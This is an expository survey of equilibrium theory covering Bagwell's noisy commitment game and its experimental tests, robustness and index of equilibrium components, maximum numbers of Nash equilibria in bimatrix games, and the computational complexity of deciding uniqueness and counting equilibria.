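Bagwell concluded that even very slight noise destroys the advantage of moving first. His theorem concerns pure strategies. Huck and Müller (1998) explain in *Perfect versus imperfect observability* that it holds if player 2 has a unique best response to each of player 1's moves. The noisy game then has the same pure equilibria as the simultaneous game. In a pure equilibrium, player 2 already knows player 1's move, so she ignores the signal. Player 1 therefore cannot influence her by moving first, and he chooses as if they moved simultaneously.

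Bagwell also derived the mixed equilibria of his example. Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) based their reply, *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, on them. They showed that the games Bagwell studied always have a mixed equilibrium close to the Stackelberg one when the noise is small, and they proposed a theory of equilibrium selection that picks it. In the example, player 1 earns 4.99 in this equilibrium and loses almost nothing to the noise.

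For an error probability ε, Huck and Müller give the probability with which player 2 answers the signal B with a in this equilibrium as

(1 − 4ε)/(2 − 4ε).

They derive it for a similar game, but it also holds for Bagwell's. It approaches 1/2 as ε falls to 0 and reaches 0 at ε = 1/4. When ε exceeds 1/4, B strictly dominates T, and player 1 has no commitment power in any equilibrium.

The reply extends to many games, but not to all. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, allow any number of leaders and followers. They show that, for generic payoffs, at least one subgame-perfect outcome of the game without noise is the limit of equilibrium outcomes as the noise vanishes, although this may fail for a given pure subgame-perfect equilibrium. They stress that the result requires generic payoffs. Bhaskar (2009), in *Commitment and observability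 in a contracting environment*, describes a natural exception in which the leader must buy an input from a supplier who sets the price. No mixed equilibrium of the noisy game comes close to the outcome under perfect observation.

Proving that an equilibrium exists also doesn't show which equilibrium players will reach. *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example* (1997) compares several models of learning and evolution. Only one, in which players continuously adjust towards best responses, always leads to the Stackelberg outcome under noise. The others allow the Cournot outcome, which is typically the only long-run result even as the noise vanishes. The pure equilibrium (B, rb) has an advantage in such models because it is strict.

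Huck and Müller tested this with 120 economics students, 40 in each of three treatments. Half were leaders and half were followers, and they played five rounds with changing partners. The table shows how many of the 20 leaders in each treatment chose the Stackelberg move.

| Error probability | First round | Fifth round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 14 |
| 1% | 13 | 19 |
| 10% | 7 | 14 |

Noise made leaders more cautious at first, but with experience most of them chose to commit. Huck and Müller suspect that some leaders in the treatment without noise varied their choices out of boredom. The published version, *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (2000), reports four treatments and also finds no support for Bagwell's prediction among experienced players.

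The followers' choices fit the mixed equilibrium less well. The equilibrium predicts that followers who see the signal for the Cournot move give the Stackelberg reply about 49% of the time with 1% noise and 37.5% of the time with 10% noise. They gave it in 4 of 18 cases with 1% noise and 7 of 48 cases with 10% noise. Most followers trusted the signal, and against such followers the Stackelberg move is the leader's best choice at both noise levels.

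## 1986–2026: Which components survive small payoff changes

In Bagwell's commitment game, the equilibria in which player 1 chooses T form a segment. A small bonus for player 2's strategy lb leaves only the equilibrium at one end, while a small observation error leaves only one near the other end. Every nearby game has an equilibrium close to the segment, but no single point of the segment is close to an equilibrium of every nearby game.

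For this reason, Kohlberg and Mertens proposed in 1986 to select sets of equilibria instead of single ones. Little is lost by this in a generic game tree, because all equilibria in a component have the same outcome. Govindan and Wilson explain in *Characterization of Hyperstability* that the main motive for considering small changes to a game was that a theory of rational play must also cover moves that are never reached in play, and small changes provide reasons why they might be reached. They add that it is also unrealistic to suppose that decisions depend on infinitely precise payoffs.

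### Payoff changes, trembles and duplicates

A component is robust if every game with sufficiently similar payoffs has an equilibrium close to that component. More exactly, for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that, if no payoff changes by more than δ, the new game has an equilibrium within distance ε of the component. Many authors say "essential" instead of "robust".

Kohlberg and Mertens also considered trembles, which force each player to give every pure strategy some tiny minimum probability. A stable set is a closed set of equilibria such that every game with small enough trembles has an equilibrium near the set, and no smaller closed set within it has this property. Trembles act like small payoff changes, because a player who chooses a row gets a weighted average of the payoffs from all rows, with almost all the weight on the chosen one. Every robust component therefore contains a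 stable set.

The converse is false. Hauk and Hurkens (1999), in *On Forward Induction and Evolutionary and Strategic Stability*, discuss an example that van Damme published in 1989:

| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 3, 3 | 0, 2 | 3, 0 |
| B | 0, 0 | 3, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Out | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

Player 1 is willing to play Out as long as player 2 plays C with probability between 1/3 and 2/3. Suppose trembles make him play T and B with small probabilities t and b. Apart from what she gets when he plays Out, player 2 earns 3t from L, 2t + 2b from C and 3b from R. L and C tie if t = 2b, and R is then worse. If the trembles produce a different ratio, player 1 can correct it by deliberately adding some T or B. He is willing to add T if she plays C with probability 1/3, and B if she plays it with probability 2/3. There is therefore always an equilibrium near the component.

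Suppose player 2's payoff at (Out, C) falls by ε. If player 1 mixes Out with T, she prefers L to C, and if he mixes Out with B, she prefers R to C. He never uses both T and B, because they give him equal payoffs only when she plays C with probability 1/2, and each then earns him 1.5, less than the 2 he gets from Out. So she never plays C, he plays T for certain, and (T, L) is the only equilibrium. The component containing Out therefore survives trembles but not all payoff changes.

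A component is hyperstable if it is robust in its own game and in every game obtained by adding duplicates of pure or mixed strategies. These duplicates should not matter, because a player can already toss a coin between two columns whether or not the table lists that mixture as a column of its own. Kohlberg and Mertens proved that every game has at least one hyperstable component. Govindan and Wilson explain that the property was attractive because such a component contains an equilibrium that satisfies backward induction in every game tree with that payoff table.

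### Two rings

In the 3 × 3 game where both players earn −1 for choosing the same number and 0 otherwise, six segments of equilibria form a ring, and uniform mixing is a separate equilibrium. Savani and von Stengel show that a small perturbation can remove the whole ring. The following one works for small ε > 0:

| | column 1 | column 2 | column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| row 1 | −1, −1 | ε, 0 | 0, ε |
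| row 2 | 0, ε | −1, −1 | ε, 0 |
| row 3 | ε, 0 | 0, ε | −1, −1 |

At each corner of the old ring, one player now gains ε by moving to the next corner. From (1, 2), player 2 moves to (1, 3). Player 1 then moves to (2, 3), and the moves continue around the ring back to (1, 2).

In any equilibrium, player 2 uses all three columns. Suppose she leaves column 1 unused. Row 1 then gives player 1 a higher payoff than row 3, so he does not use row 3. Without row 3, column 3 gives player 2 a higher payoff than column 2, so she plays only column 3. Player 1's best response is row 2, but player 2's best response to row 2 is column 1, a contradiction. The same argument applies to the other columns. Since player 2 uses all three columns, they must give her equal payoffs, which happens only if player 1 mixes uniformly. He therefore uses all three rows, and these give him equal payoffs only if player 2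 also mixes uniformly.

The second ring comes from Kohlberg and Mertens's own example. Adding constants to columns of player 1's table and to rows of player 2's, which leaves best responses unchanged, brings it into this form:

| | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| t | 0, 0 | 0, −2 | 0, 0 |
| m | −2, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| b | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, −1 |

Again there are six cells in which both players earn 0, and segments join them into a ring:

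(t, L), (t, R), (m, R), (m, M), (b, M), (b, L), and back to (t, L).

In the first game, both players lose in each of the other three cells. Here only player 2 loses at (t, M), and only player 1 loses at (m, L). Player 1 never loses in row t, so m can be a best response only if L has probability zero. By symmetry, M can be a best response only if t has probability zero. No equilibrium therefore uses all the strategies, and the ring contains every equilibrium. Its index is therefore +1, while the first ring has index 0.

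A ring that contains every equilibrium must be robust, since every nearby game has an equilibrium and it cannot be far from the ring. But the perturbation determines where on the ring it lies. Small bonuses for t and L, whatever the opponent does, leave only (t, L). To leave only (m, M), on the opposite side, we can give

- player 1 a bonus of ε at (b, L) and (b, M), and 2ε at (m, M);
- player 2 a bonus of ε at (t, L), (m, L) and (b, M), and 2ε at (m, M).

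Column L is now strictly better than R. Once R is gone, b is strictly better than t, and once t is gone, M is strictly better than L. Against M, player 1 chooses m.

Savani and von Stengel write that a suitable perturbation can put the only equilibrium near any point of this ring, but if no strategies are added, this fails in the interiors of the two segments that meet at (t, L). It holds at the corners and on the other four segments. At the point where player 1 mixes t and b equally and player 2 plays L, for example, player 2's other columns give her at least 1/2 less than L. If the payoffs change slightly, she therefore still plays L with certainty in any equilibrium near this point. Player 1 can then mix t and b only if they earn the same against L, in which case he can also mix them in many other proportions, so the equilibrium is not the only one.

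A duplicate removes the obstacle. *O’Neill’s Theorem for Games* adds a copy L′ of column L and perturbs the enlarged game. In the present form of the payoffs, the result is

| | L | L′ | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t | ε, 0 | 0, ε | ε, −2 | ε, 0 |
| m | −2, 0 | −2, ε | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| b | 0, ε | ε, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, −1 |

Row t strictly dominates m, and an equal mixture of L and L′ strictly dominates both M and R. In the remaining four cells, player 1 prefers (t, L) and (b, L′) while player 2 prefers the other two, as in matching pennies. In the only equilibrium, each player mixes equally between their two remaining strategies. Since L and L′ are the same strategy in the original game, this equilibrium corresponds to the chosen point there.

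The same point can also have index −1. If player 2's bonuses in those four cells move to (t, L) and (b, L′), the players want to coordinate. The game then has three equilibria, two strict ones with index +1 and the equal mixture with index −1.

### Nonzero index implies robustness

After a small payoff change, the indices of the equilibria near a component still add up to the component's index. That sum would be 0 if no equilibrium remained nearby, so a component with nonzero index is robust.

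Govindan and Wilson extend this to games with duplicates. The component can be surrounded by a small region with no other equilibria in it or on its boundary. At every strategy pair on the boundary, some player can gain by deviating. Because the boundary is closed and bounded, the best available gain there is always at least some positive number d. If every payoff changes by less than d/2, some player can still gain by deviating at each boundary point, so no equilibrium can cross the boundary and the indices inside have the same sum as before.

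Duplicates do not affect the size of these gains. Every strategy pair in the enlarged game has the same payoffs as some pair in the original, so the same d works for any number of duplicates. A component with nonzero index is therefore hyperstable, and a single bound on the payoff changes is enough for all the enlarged games. In *Robust Equilibria in Generic Extensive-Form Games*, Pahl and Pimienta (2025) call this stronger property uniform hyperstability.

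### A robust component with index 0

In the 1990s, Govindan and Wilson conjectured that every robust component has a nonzero index. Hauk and Hurkens (2002) refuted this with the following game.

| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 5, 4 | −15, 0 | −11, 2 |
| M | −23, 0 | −1, 8 | 3, 1 |
| B | −1, 2 | −21, −2 | 1, 3 |
| Out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The pair (T, L) is a strict equilibrium, so its index is +1. In all other equilibria, player 1 chooses Out and player 2 mixes so that none of player 1's other rows earns more than 0. These mixtures form a hexagon, so these equilibria form a single component, which must have index 0.

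Only one kind of payoff change matters here, because the component's other features vary continuously with the payoffs. Suppose player 2 receives small bonuses e₁, e₂ and e₃, positive or negative, for playing L, C and R when player 1 chooses Out. Three corners of the hexagon then cover all cases:

| Bonuses | Row that player 1 adds to Out | Player 2's probabilities of L, C and R |
|---|---|---|
| e₃ ≥ e₁ and e₂ ≤ 2e₃ − e₁ | T | 11/16, 0, 5/16 |
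| e₃ < e₁ and e₂ ≤ 5e₁ − 4e₃ | B | 1/2, 0, 1/2 |
| all others | T | 3/4, 1/4, 0 |

In the first case, player 2's mixture makes T and Out equally good for player 1. Let s be the ratio of the probability of T to that of Out. Divided by the probability of Out, player 2's expected payoffs are 4s + e₁ from L, e₂ from C and 2s + e₃ from R. L and R tie if s = (e₃ − e₁)/2, which is small and not negative, and C is then no better because e₂ ≤ 2e₃ − e₁. The other two cases work in the same way. In the last, L and C tie if s = (e₂ − e₁)/4.

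The component has index 0 because the indices of the equilibria near it cancel. For example, a bonus for L alone leaves two equilibria nearby. In one, player 2 plays L and R with probability 1/2 each, and player 1 mixes Out and B. In the other, player 2 mixes three strategies with probabilities 31/282, 10/282 and 241/282, and player 1 mixes Out, M and B. One equilibrium has index +1 and the other −1, but no choice of bonuses makes both disappear.

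This discrepancy between index and robustness cannot occur at isolated equilibria of bimatrix games, by Jansen's theorem. For three or more players, Pahl proves a similar result for isolated equilibria in which everyone uses every strategy, if the matrix of derivatives of the indifference conditions has rank one below full. The result covers Solan and Solan's three-player example, whose mixed equilibrium has index 0 and is therefore not robust. Without the rank condition, it is still unknown whether such an equilibrium can have index 0 and be robust, though Pahl expects that an example exists.

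### How duplicates restore the equivalence

Hauk and Hurkens also showed that their component is not hyperstable. They added a column z that duplicates the mixture of L with probability 61/81 and C with probability 20/81, and raised player 2's payoff at (Out, z) by ε. The only equilibrium of the resulting game is (T, L).

If player 1 chose only Out, player 2 would choose z, and T earns him 5/81 against z. If he mixed Out with T, z would still be better for her than C and R, so she would use only L and z. He prefers T to Out against both. If he mixed Out with just one of M and B, that row would not be a best response to the columns she would then use.

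He would therefore have to mix Out with both M and B. These three rows tie only against the mixture (31/282, 10/282, 241/282). R is now better for player 2 than L, so she would have to build this mixture from C, R and z. She cannot do this because z contains too much C for its amount of L. The ratio of C to L is 20/61, or about 0.328, in z, but only 10/31, or about 0.323, in the mixture she needs. At the corner (3/4, 1/4, 0), the ratio is 1/3. If the ratio in z were 1/3 or higher, T would not beat Out against z, so the construction works only because 20/61 lies between 10/31 and 1/3.

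In his 2004 thesis, von Schemde proved that, for components in which a player of a bimatrix game takes an outside option, robustness in all games with duplicates is equivalent to a nonzero index. Govindan and Wilson then proved a version for every component of every finite game, in work published in 2005:

*A component is uniformly hyperstable exactly when its index is nonzero.*

Govindan and Wilson still had to prove that a component of index 0 fails the test. They first find small bonuses that vary with the players' current strategies, such that no strategy pair near the component is an equilibrium of the game with the bonuses for that pair. An ordinary payoff table usually cannot provide such bonuses, because a player's expected payoff changes linearly with the opponent's probabilities. They therefore divide the mixed strategies into small cells and add every corner of a cell as a duplicate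 pure strategy. The table can then contain a separate bonus for each corner that the opponent plays.

Players might still mix corners of distant cells, and the average of those bonuses could then be wrong for the resulting mixture. To prevent this, the proof subtracts a small penalty from the payoff of each duplicate. The penalties come from a convex function that is linear on each cell but changes slope from one cell to the next, so the way to produce any mixture with the smallest average penalty uses only the corners of the cell that contains it. The average bonus is then the required one, and no equilibrium near the component remains.

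This argument may need different duplicates for different sizes of payoff change. It therefore rules out uniform hyperstability, but it does not produce a single enlarged game in which arbitrarily small changes remove the component, as adding column z does for Hauk and Hurkens's game. Pahl and Pimienta resolved this case for two-player game trees with perfect recall by showing that, for almost all payoffs at the endpoints, a component is hyperstable exactly when its index is nonzero.

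They illustrate the proof with an entry game. Player 1 can choose Out, which gives both players 2, or enter a game in which both move simultaneously:

| | l | r |
|---|---|---|
| L | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| R | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Entering and playing (L, l) is a strict equilibrium, so the component where player 1 chooses Out has index 0. On that component, player 2 would play r with probability at least 1/3 if player 1 entered, which keeps player 1 out. Two of the three equilibria of the simultaneous game satisfy this condition. One is (R, r), with index +1. In the other, with index −1, player 1 plays L and player 2 plays r, each with probability 3/4.

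Since these indices add up to 0, one can add duplicates to the simultaneous game and change its payoffs slightly so that no equilibrium satisfying the condition remains. Suppose chance forces the players into this altered game with a small probability. Player 2 does not know whether she is moving because of chance or because player 1 entered. If he always chose Out, she would know that she was moving because of chance, and the players would have to play an equilibrium of the altered game. In every such equilibrium she plays r too rarely to deter entry, so he would enter. Lowering the probability of the chance move makes the total change in payoffs as small as desired without requiring new duplicates.

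In larger trees, the moves off the path of play do not always form a separate subgame, so Pahl and Pimienta define an "excluded game" for each player. In this game, that player chooses among visible deviations and the other player chooses replies at moves off the path. If the component has index 0, the replies that deter deviations have index 0 in at least one excluded game, and the same construction applies to that game.

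### Selecting components by their index

These theorems make hyperstability practical to use. Its definition refers to infinitely many enlarged games and all their perturbations, but the index, a single integer that depends only on the original game, determines whether a component is hyperstable. For generic two-player trees, Pahl and Pimienta also interpret their result axiomatically. A theory that selects all closed connected sets of equilibria that are robust to payoff changes and unaffected by duplicate strategies selects exactly the components with nonzero index.

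Other axioms start from rational play instead of perturbations. Govindan and Wilson (2006), in *Sufficient conditions for stable equilibria*, require that redundant strategies make no difference and that players satisfy a strong form of backward induction. Any refinement with these two properties selects a set that is stable in Kohlberg and Mertens's sense. Stability requires robustness only to trembles, so this result does not by itself require the set to have a nonzero index. Pahl lists Govindan and Wilson's 2025 paper on generic trees among recent work to which robustness to payoff changes is fundamental.

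A component with nonzero index may still contain equilibria that use weakly dominated strategies. In Bagwell's game, the component on which player 1 chooses T has index +1, but player 2 uses column la in all of its equilibria except one, although lb weakly dominates la. Govindan and Wilson recommend choosing a component by its index first and then applying further criteria within it. The order changes the result in van Damme's game, where starting with the index eliminates the component with Out, but starting with trembles admits a stable set inside it.

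Some authors would keep only equilibria and components with positive index. An isolated equilibrium with index −1 is unstable under every adjustment process in which players move towards higher payoffs. McLennan (2016), in *The Index +1 Principle*, concludes that only equilibria with index +1 are empirically relevant. *O'Neill's Theorem for Games* gives a related reason for whole components. Every sufficiently small generic perturbation has an equilibrium with index +1 near a component with positive index, even after one adds duplicate strategies, but some perturbations leave only equilibria with index −1 near a component with negative index.

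*On Sustainable Equilibria* also supports selecting the components with positive index, using axioms. In generic games, it selects the equilibria that can be made unique by adding inferior strategies, which are those with index +1. To extend this rule to degenerate games, it requires solutions to be connected, robust and independent of duplicate strategies. Selecting all components with positive index meets these requirements. If robustness must also hold uniformly across all games with duplicates, every extension of the rule must select only from these components.

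The argument from adjustment processes is weakened by the fact that an equilibrium with index +1 can be unstable. Suppose two players each choose one of three options, and each earns 10 if they match and 0 otherwise. Choosing each option with probability 1/3 is an equilibrium with index +1. Among all strategy pairs in which both players use the same probabilities, it gives them the lowest payoff, 10/3. Natural adjustment processes raise that payoff and so lead away from the equilibrium.

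There may also be no component with index +1. Hauk and Hurkens give this example, in which player 1 can again take an outside option:

| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 6, 6 | 2, 2 | 0, 7 |
| M | 2, 2 | 6, 6 | 0, 0 |
| B | 0, 0 | 7, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Out | 3, 0 | 3, 0 | 3, 0 |

Without Out, the game has three equilibria, which give player 1 payoffs of 4, 8/3 and 1. Only the first gives player 1 more than Out does. In that equilibrium, player 1 plays T and M with probability 1/2 each, player 2 plays L and C with probability 1/2 each, and the index is −1. The component with Out is convex and has index 2. Both components are hyperstable and have a nonzero index, so neither property distinguishes them. Requiring a positive index selects the component with Out.

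Van Damme's principle of forward induction favours the other component. If player 1 gives up a guaranteed payoff of 3, player 2 should infer that he expects 4 and intends to mix T and M. Her best responses to this mixture are L, C and any combination of the two. Each gives him 4, so he gains by entering even if she does not choose her exact equilibrium probabilities.

Evolutionary arguments support neither choice. A component can be stable only if its index equals its Euler characteristic. Both components have Euler characteristic 1, but their indices are −1 and 2.

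## 1989–2026: How many components there can be and how hard they are to count

Selecting components by their index requires knowing which components a game has. Most bounds on the number of components began as bounds on the number of equilibria in nondegenerate games. For games with large payoff tables, even deciding whether there is more than one component is computationally hard.

### Three counts

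Even when a bimatrix game has infinitely many equilibria, it has finitely many extreme equilibria, maximal Nash subsets and components. These three counts are equal in a nondegenerate game but can differ in a degenerate one.

| Game | Extreme equilibria | Maximal Nash subsets | Components |
|---|---|---|---|
| threat game | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| two segments that meet at a corner | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| choosing different numbers from 1 to 3 (the ring) | 7 | 7 | 2 |
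| choosing different numbers from 1 to 4 | 13 | 15 | 2 |
| Bagwell's commitment game | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Every component contains at least one extreme equilibrium and one maximal Nash subset, so a game never has more components than it has of either. Either of those two counts can exceed the other. In the game where the players choose among n ≥ 3 numbers, the extreme equilibria are the n(n − 1) pairs of different numbers and the uniform mixture. Each way of dividing the numbers between the players, with at least one number for each, gives a maximal Nash subset, and the uniform mixture is one more, for a total of 2ⁿ − 1. With ten numbers, there are 91 extreme equilibria and 1,023 maximal Nash subsets, but only two components.

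The number of equilibria a program prints can therefore differ from both the number of equilibria in the game and the number of components. In *On testing degeneracy of bi-matrix games*, Campbell and Knight solve a degenerate 3 × 2 game with the mathematics software Sage, which prints three equilibria. Two of them are the ends of a line segment of equilibria, so the game has infinitely many equilibria in two components.

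### Even numbers of components

A nondegenerate game has an odd number of equilibria because each has index +1 or −1 and the indices sum to +1. This argument fails for components because their indices can be any integer. The threat game has two components, with indices 0 and +1, and the game with four numbers also has two, with indices +2 and −1.

The sum still restricts parity, since integers add up to an odd number only if an odd number of them are odd:

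*Every bimatrix game has an odd number of components with odd index.*

### The conjecture of Quint and Shubik

In a nondegenerate game, no two equilibria share a vertex of P or of Q, so the number of equilibria is at most the number of nonzero vertices of either polytope. In an m × n game, P has dimension m and at most m + n facets. A theorem that McMullen published in 1970 gives the largest number of vertices such a polytope can have. For n × n games with n = 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, this maximum is 4, 8, 20, 42 and 112, including the vertex 0.

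Suppose both players earn 1 if they choose the same option out of n, and 0 otherwise. Each nonempty set of options gives one equilibrium, in which both players mix equally over that set, so this game has 2ⁿ − 1 equilibria. Quint and Shubik conjectured in the 1990s that no nondegenerate n × n game has more. The vertex bound proves this for n ≤ 3. Keiding (1997) and McLennan and Park (1999) proved it for n = 4.

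In 1999 von Stengel refuted the conjecture with a 6 × 6 game that has 75 equilibria, more than the conjectured maximum of 63. He used dual cyclic polytopes, which have as many vertices as McMullen's theorem allows. When such a polytope has dimension 6 and 12 facets, each vertex corresponds to a string of six ones and six zeros, where the ones mark the facets that contain it. A string corresponds to a vertex exactly when every run of ones between two zeros has even length.

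Both players have this polytope, but in Q labels 1 and 2 are swapped, as are 3 and 4, and so on. A vertex of P then belongs to an equilibrium if its string still satisfies the rule after we exchange zeros and ones and swap positions in the same pairs. For example, the block 0110 becomes 1001 and then 0110 again. Of the 112 vertices, 76 meet this condition, including the one that represents the artificial equilibrium. For large n, the construction gives about 2.4ⁿ/√n equilibria, while the vertex bound grows like 2.6ⁿ/√n.

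### Stable sets and the 5 × 5 case

The case n = 5 remained open until 2025, when Ickstadt, Theobald and von Stengel used the index as their main tool to prove the bound of 31 in *A Stable-Set Bound and Maximal Numbers of Nash Equilibria in Bimatrix Games*.

Suppose (x, y) and (x′, y′) are equilibria and an edge of P joins x and x′. These vertices have the same labels, except that x has a label h where x′ has a label g. Since y has the labels that x lacks, and y′ has those that x′ lacks, y and y′ also have the same labels, except that y has g where y′ has h. An edge of Q therefore joins y and y′. The path from (x, y) through (x′, y) to (x′, y′) is a Lemke–Howson path with missing label h, so the two equilibria have opposite indices.

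Equilibria with the same index thus never occupy neighbouring vertices of P. A stable set is a set of vertices in which no two are neighbours. If we include the artificial equilibrium, half of all equilibria have index +1 and half have index −1, so they occupy two disjoint stable sets of equal size. The total size of the largest such pair in the graph of P is therefore an upper bound on the number of equilibria. For instance, a triangular face contains at most two equilibrium vertices, which Keiding had already used for n = 4.

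In a 5 × 5 game, P has dimension 5 and up to ten facets. If it has ten and every two of them meet, P has 42 vertices and belongs to one of 159,375 known types. A computer search of these types found no stable set of more than 16 vertices, so such a game has at most 32 equilibria including the artificial one, or 31 Nash equilibria.

If two facets of P do not meet, P has at most 40 vertices, but nobody has a complete list of the possible types. The proof therefore examines the two disjoint facets, which are four-dimensional polytopes with at most eight facets each. The stable-set bound also applies to a single facet, because the equilibria on it are equilibria of a game with one strategy removed, after relabelling if necessary. Of the 37 types with eight facets, 35 have at least four vertices that cannot belong to equilibria. If both disjoint facets are of these types, at most 40 − 8 = 32 vertices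 of P can belong to equilibria.

The other two types are the four-dimensional cube and a polytope with 17 vertices. Ickstadt, Theobald and von Stengel use a list of all 1,142 four-dimensional types with nine facets to help rule out more than 32 equilibria in these cases and for facets of simpler shape.

### Games with more columns than rows

*Equilibrium Numbers in Non-Square Bimatrix Games* (Ickstadt, Theobald and von Stengel, 2026) determines the maximum for several sizes of non-square games. With three rows and n columns, P is a three-dimensional polytope with at most 2n + 2 vertices. If all of them belong to equilibria, the indices alternate around each face, so every face has an even number of sides.

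This is impossible for n = 4. If a polytope had ten vertices and seven even-sided faces, the faces would have to be six quadrilaterals and one hexagon, and no such polytope exists. Since the number of equilibria including the artificial one is even, at most eight vertices can belong to equilibria, so there are at most seven Nash equilibria.

Suitable polytopes exist for n = 3 and every n ≥ 5. Three colours are enough to colour their faces so that the three faces at each vertex have different colours. If the colours stand for player 1's rows, and each column gives him a payoff of 1 in the row of its colour and 0 elsewhere, every vertex belongs to an equilibrium. The following game with six columns is an example.

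| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| row 1 | 1, 9 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 2 | 0, 4 | 0, 4 |
| row 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 9 | 0, 0 | 0, 4 | 1, 2 | 0, 4 |
| row 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 9 | 0, 4 | 0, 4 | 1, 2 |

The game has 13 equilibria. In six of them, player 1 uses one or two rows, and player 2 uses the columns with the same numbers. In the other seven, player 1 uses all three rows, and player 2 plays three columns with probability 1/3 each, taking one from each of the pairs 1 and 4, 2 and 5, and 3 and 6. There are eight ways to choose these columns, and only the choice of 1, 2 and 3 gives no equilibrium. Player 1 would have to play each row with probability 1/3 to make those columns tie, and player 2 would then get 3 from each of them but 10/3 from column 4.

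For 4 × 5 games, the stable-set bound leaves 39 possible types for P and 68 for Q. A program tested every pair of types with all 9! ways of labelling the facets and found at most 17 Nash equilibria.

| Size of the game | Vertex bound | Most equilibria in a nondegenerate game |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 × 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 × 4 | 9 | 7 |
| 3 × n, n ≥ 5 | 2n + 1 | 2n + 1 |
| 4 × 4 | 19 | 15 |
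| 4 × 5 | 26 | 17 |
| 5 × 5 | 41 | 31 |
| 6 × 6 | 111 | at least 75 |

If the number of rows is fixed and the number of columns n grows, dual cyclic polytopes give games in which all but a fraction of order 1/n of the vertices of P belong to equilibria. In the 23 November 2026 version of their paper, Ickstadt and colleagues conjecture that von Stengel's construction gives the maximum number of equilibria whenever both players have an even number of strategies. For 6 × 6 games, they prove that 75 is the most equilibria that two dual cyclic polytopes can give. They warn that these games are "numerically brittle" because the payoffs need many exact digits, and rounding them changes the number of equilibria.

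### Bounds for components

These bounds assume nondegeneracy, but in degenerate games some of them extend to components. *On the structure of the set of Nash equilibria of weakly nondegenerate bimatrix games* (1998) considers a class of games whose equilibrium sets may be infinite. It shows that an n × n game in this class has at most φ(n) components, where φ(n) is an earlier upper bound on the number of equilibria in nondegenerate games, with

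2ⁿ − 1 ≤ φ(n) ≤ (27/4)^(n/2) − 1.

The vertex bound holds for the components of every bimatrix game. Each component contains an extreme equilibrium, and hence a vertex x of P. The strategies y that form an equilibrium with x correspond to the points of Q that have all the labels x lacks. These points form a face of Q, which is convex, so all equilibria that use x lie in the same component. Different components therefore use different nonzero vertices of P. This limits a 3 × 3 game to at most 7 components and a 5 × 5 game to at most 41.

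The sharper bounds also apply to components with nonzero index. A small payoff change can make the game nondegenerate, and at least |k| equilibria then lie near a component of index k. In a 5 × 5 game, the absolute values of the indices therefore sum to at most 31, so at most 31 components have nonzero index. This argument does not limit the number of components with index 0, since a payoff change may leave no equilibrium near such a component.

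### Deciding uniqueness and counting

Gilboa and Zemel (1989), in *Nash and correlated equilibria*, proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a game has only one Nash equilibrium. The same question can be answered in polynomial time for correlated equilibria, in which a mediator may coordinate the players' choices.

In *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria*, Conitzer and Sandholm obtain many such results from one construction. It turns a logical formula into a symmetric game whose equilibria, apart from one, correspond to the ways of making the formula true. The formula has n variables and consists of clauses, each requiring at least one of its literals (variables or their negations) to be true.

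In one version of the game, each player names a literal, tests a variable, tests a clause, or quits. Testing a variable covers the variable and its negation, and testing a clause covers its literals.

| Own choice | Other player's choice | Own payoff |
|---|---|---|
| literal | any literal except its negation | 1 |
| literal | its negation, a test, or quitting | −2 |
| test | a literal that the test covers | 2 − n |
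| test | any other literal | 2 |
| test | a test, or quitting | −2 |
| quit | quit | 0 |
| quit | anything else | 1 |

Both players quitting is an equilibrium. If an assignment makes the formula true, there is another equilibrium in which both players name each of its n true literals with probability 1/n. They never contradict each other, so each earns 1. A player who switched to quitting would also earn 1. A player who switched to a test that covers a fraction f of the other player's literals would earn 2 − nf on average, which is 1 for the test of a variable and at most 1 for the test of a clause.

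There are no other equilibria. When neither player quits, their payoffs sum to at most 2, and they reach 2 only if both name literals that do not contradict each other. If the sum is below 2, one of them would gain by quitting. If either player sometimes quits, the other does better to quit too. In any equilibrium other than (quit, quit), both players therefore name only literals and earn 1. Each player must name literals of each variable with total probability 1/n and use at least one literal from every clause, because otherwise the other player could earn more than 1 with a test. Since the players never contradict each other, both use the same literal for each variable, and these literals make the formula true.

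The number of equilibria is therefore the number of satisfying assignments plus one, and deciding whether there is a second equilibrium is as hard as deciding whether the formula can be true. Counting satisfying assignments is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP, so counting equilibria is #P-hard too. Every equilibrium in this game is isolated and so is its own component, which makes counting components #P-hard as well.

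The extra equilibria depend on ties, because quitting and the tests of variables are unplayed best responses in each of them. They would all disappear if quitting earned 1 + ε instead of 1 against everything else, so they have index 0, and (quit, quit) has index +1. These games therefore always have exactly one component of nonzero index, which makes counting such components trivial.

However, deciding whether a game has a unique equilibrium is hard even without ties. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, explain that Gilboa and Zemel reduce the problem of finding k nodes of a graph that are all joined to one another to deciding whether an equilibrium with a given payoff exists. The payoff bounds leave some slack, so tiny random changes can make the game nondegenerate without changing the answer. Randomness is unnecessary because an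 explicit perturbation by Kontogiannis and colleagues makes any bimatrix game with rational payoffs nondegenerate in polynomial time, contrary to Biggar and colleagues' claim that doing this without randomness would require solving an NP-hard problem.

Some counting problems remain hard even when every payoff is 0 or 1. *The Complexity of Computational Problems about Nash Equilibria in Symmetric Win-Lose Games* (2019) constructs such games from formulas and counts their uniform equilibria, in which each player mixes equally over the strategies in use. A game has as many uniform equilibria as the square of the number of assignments that satisfy its formula, so counting them is #P-hard.

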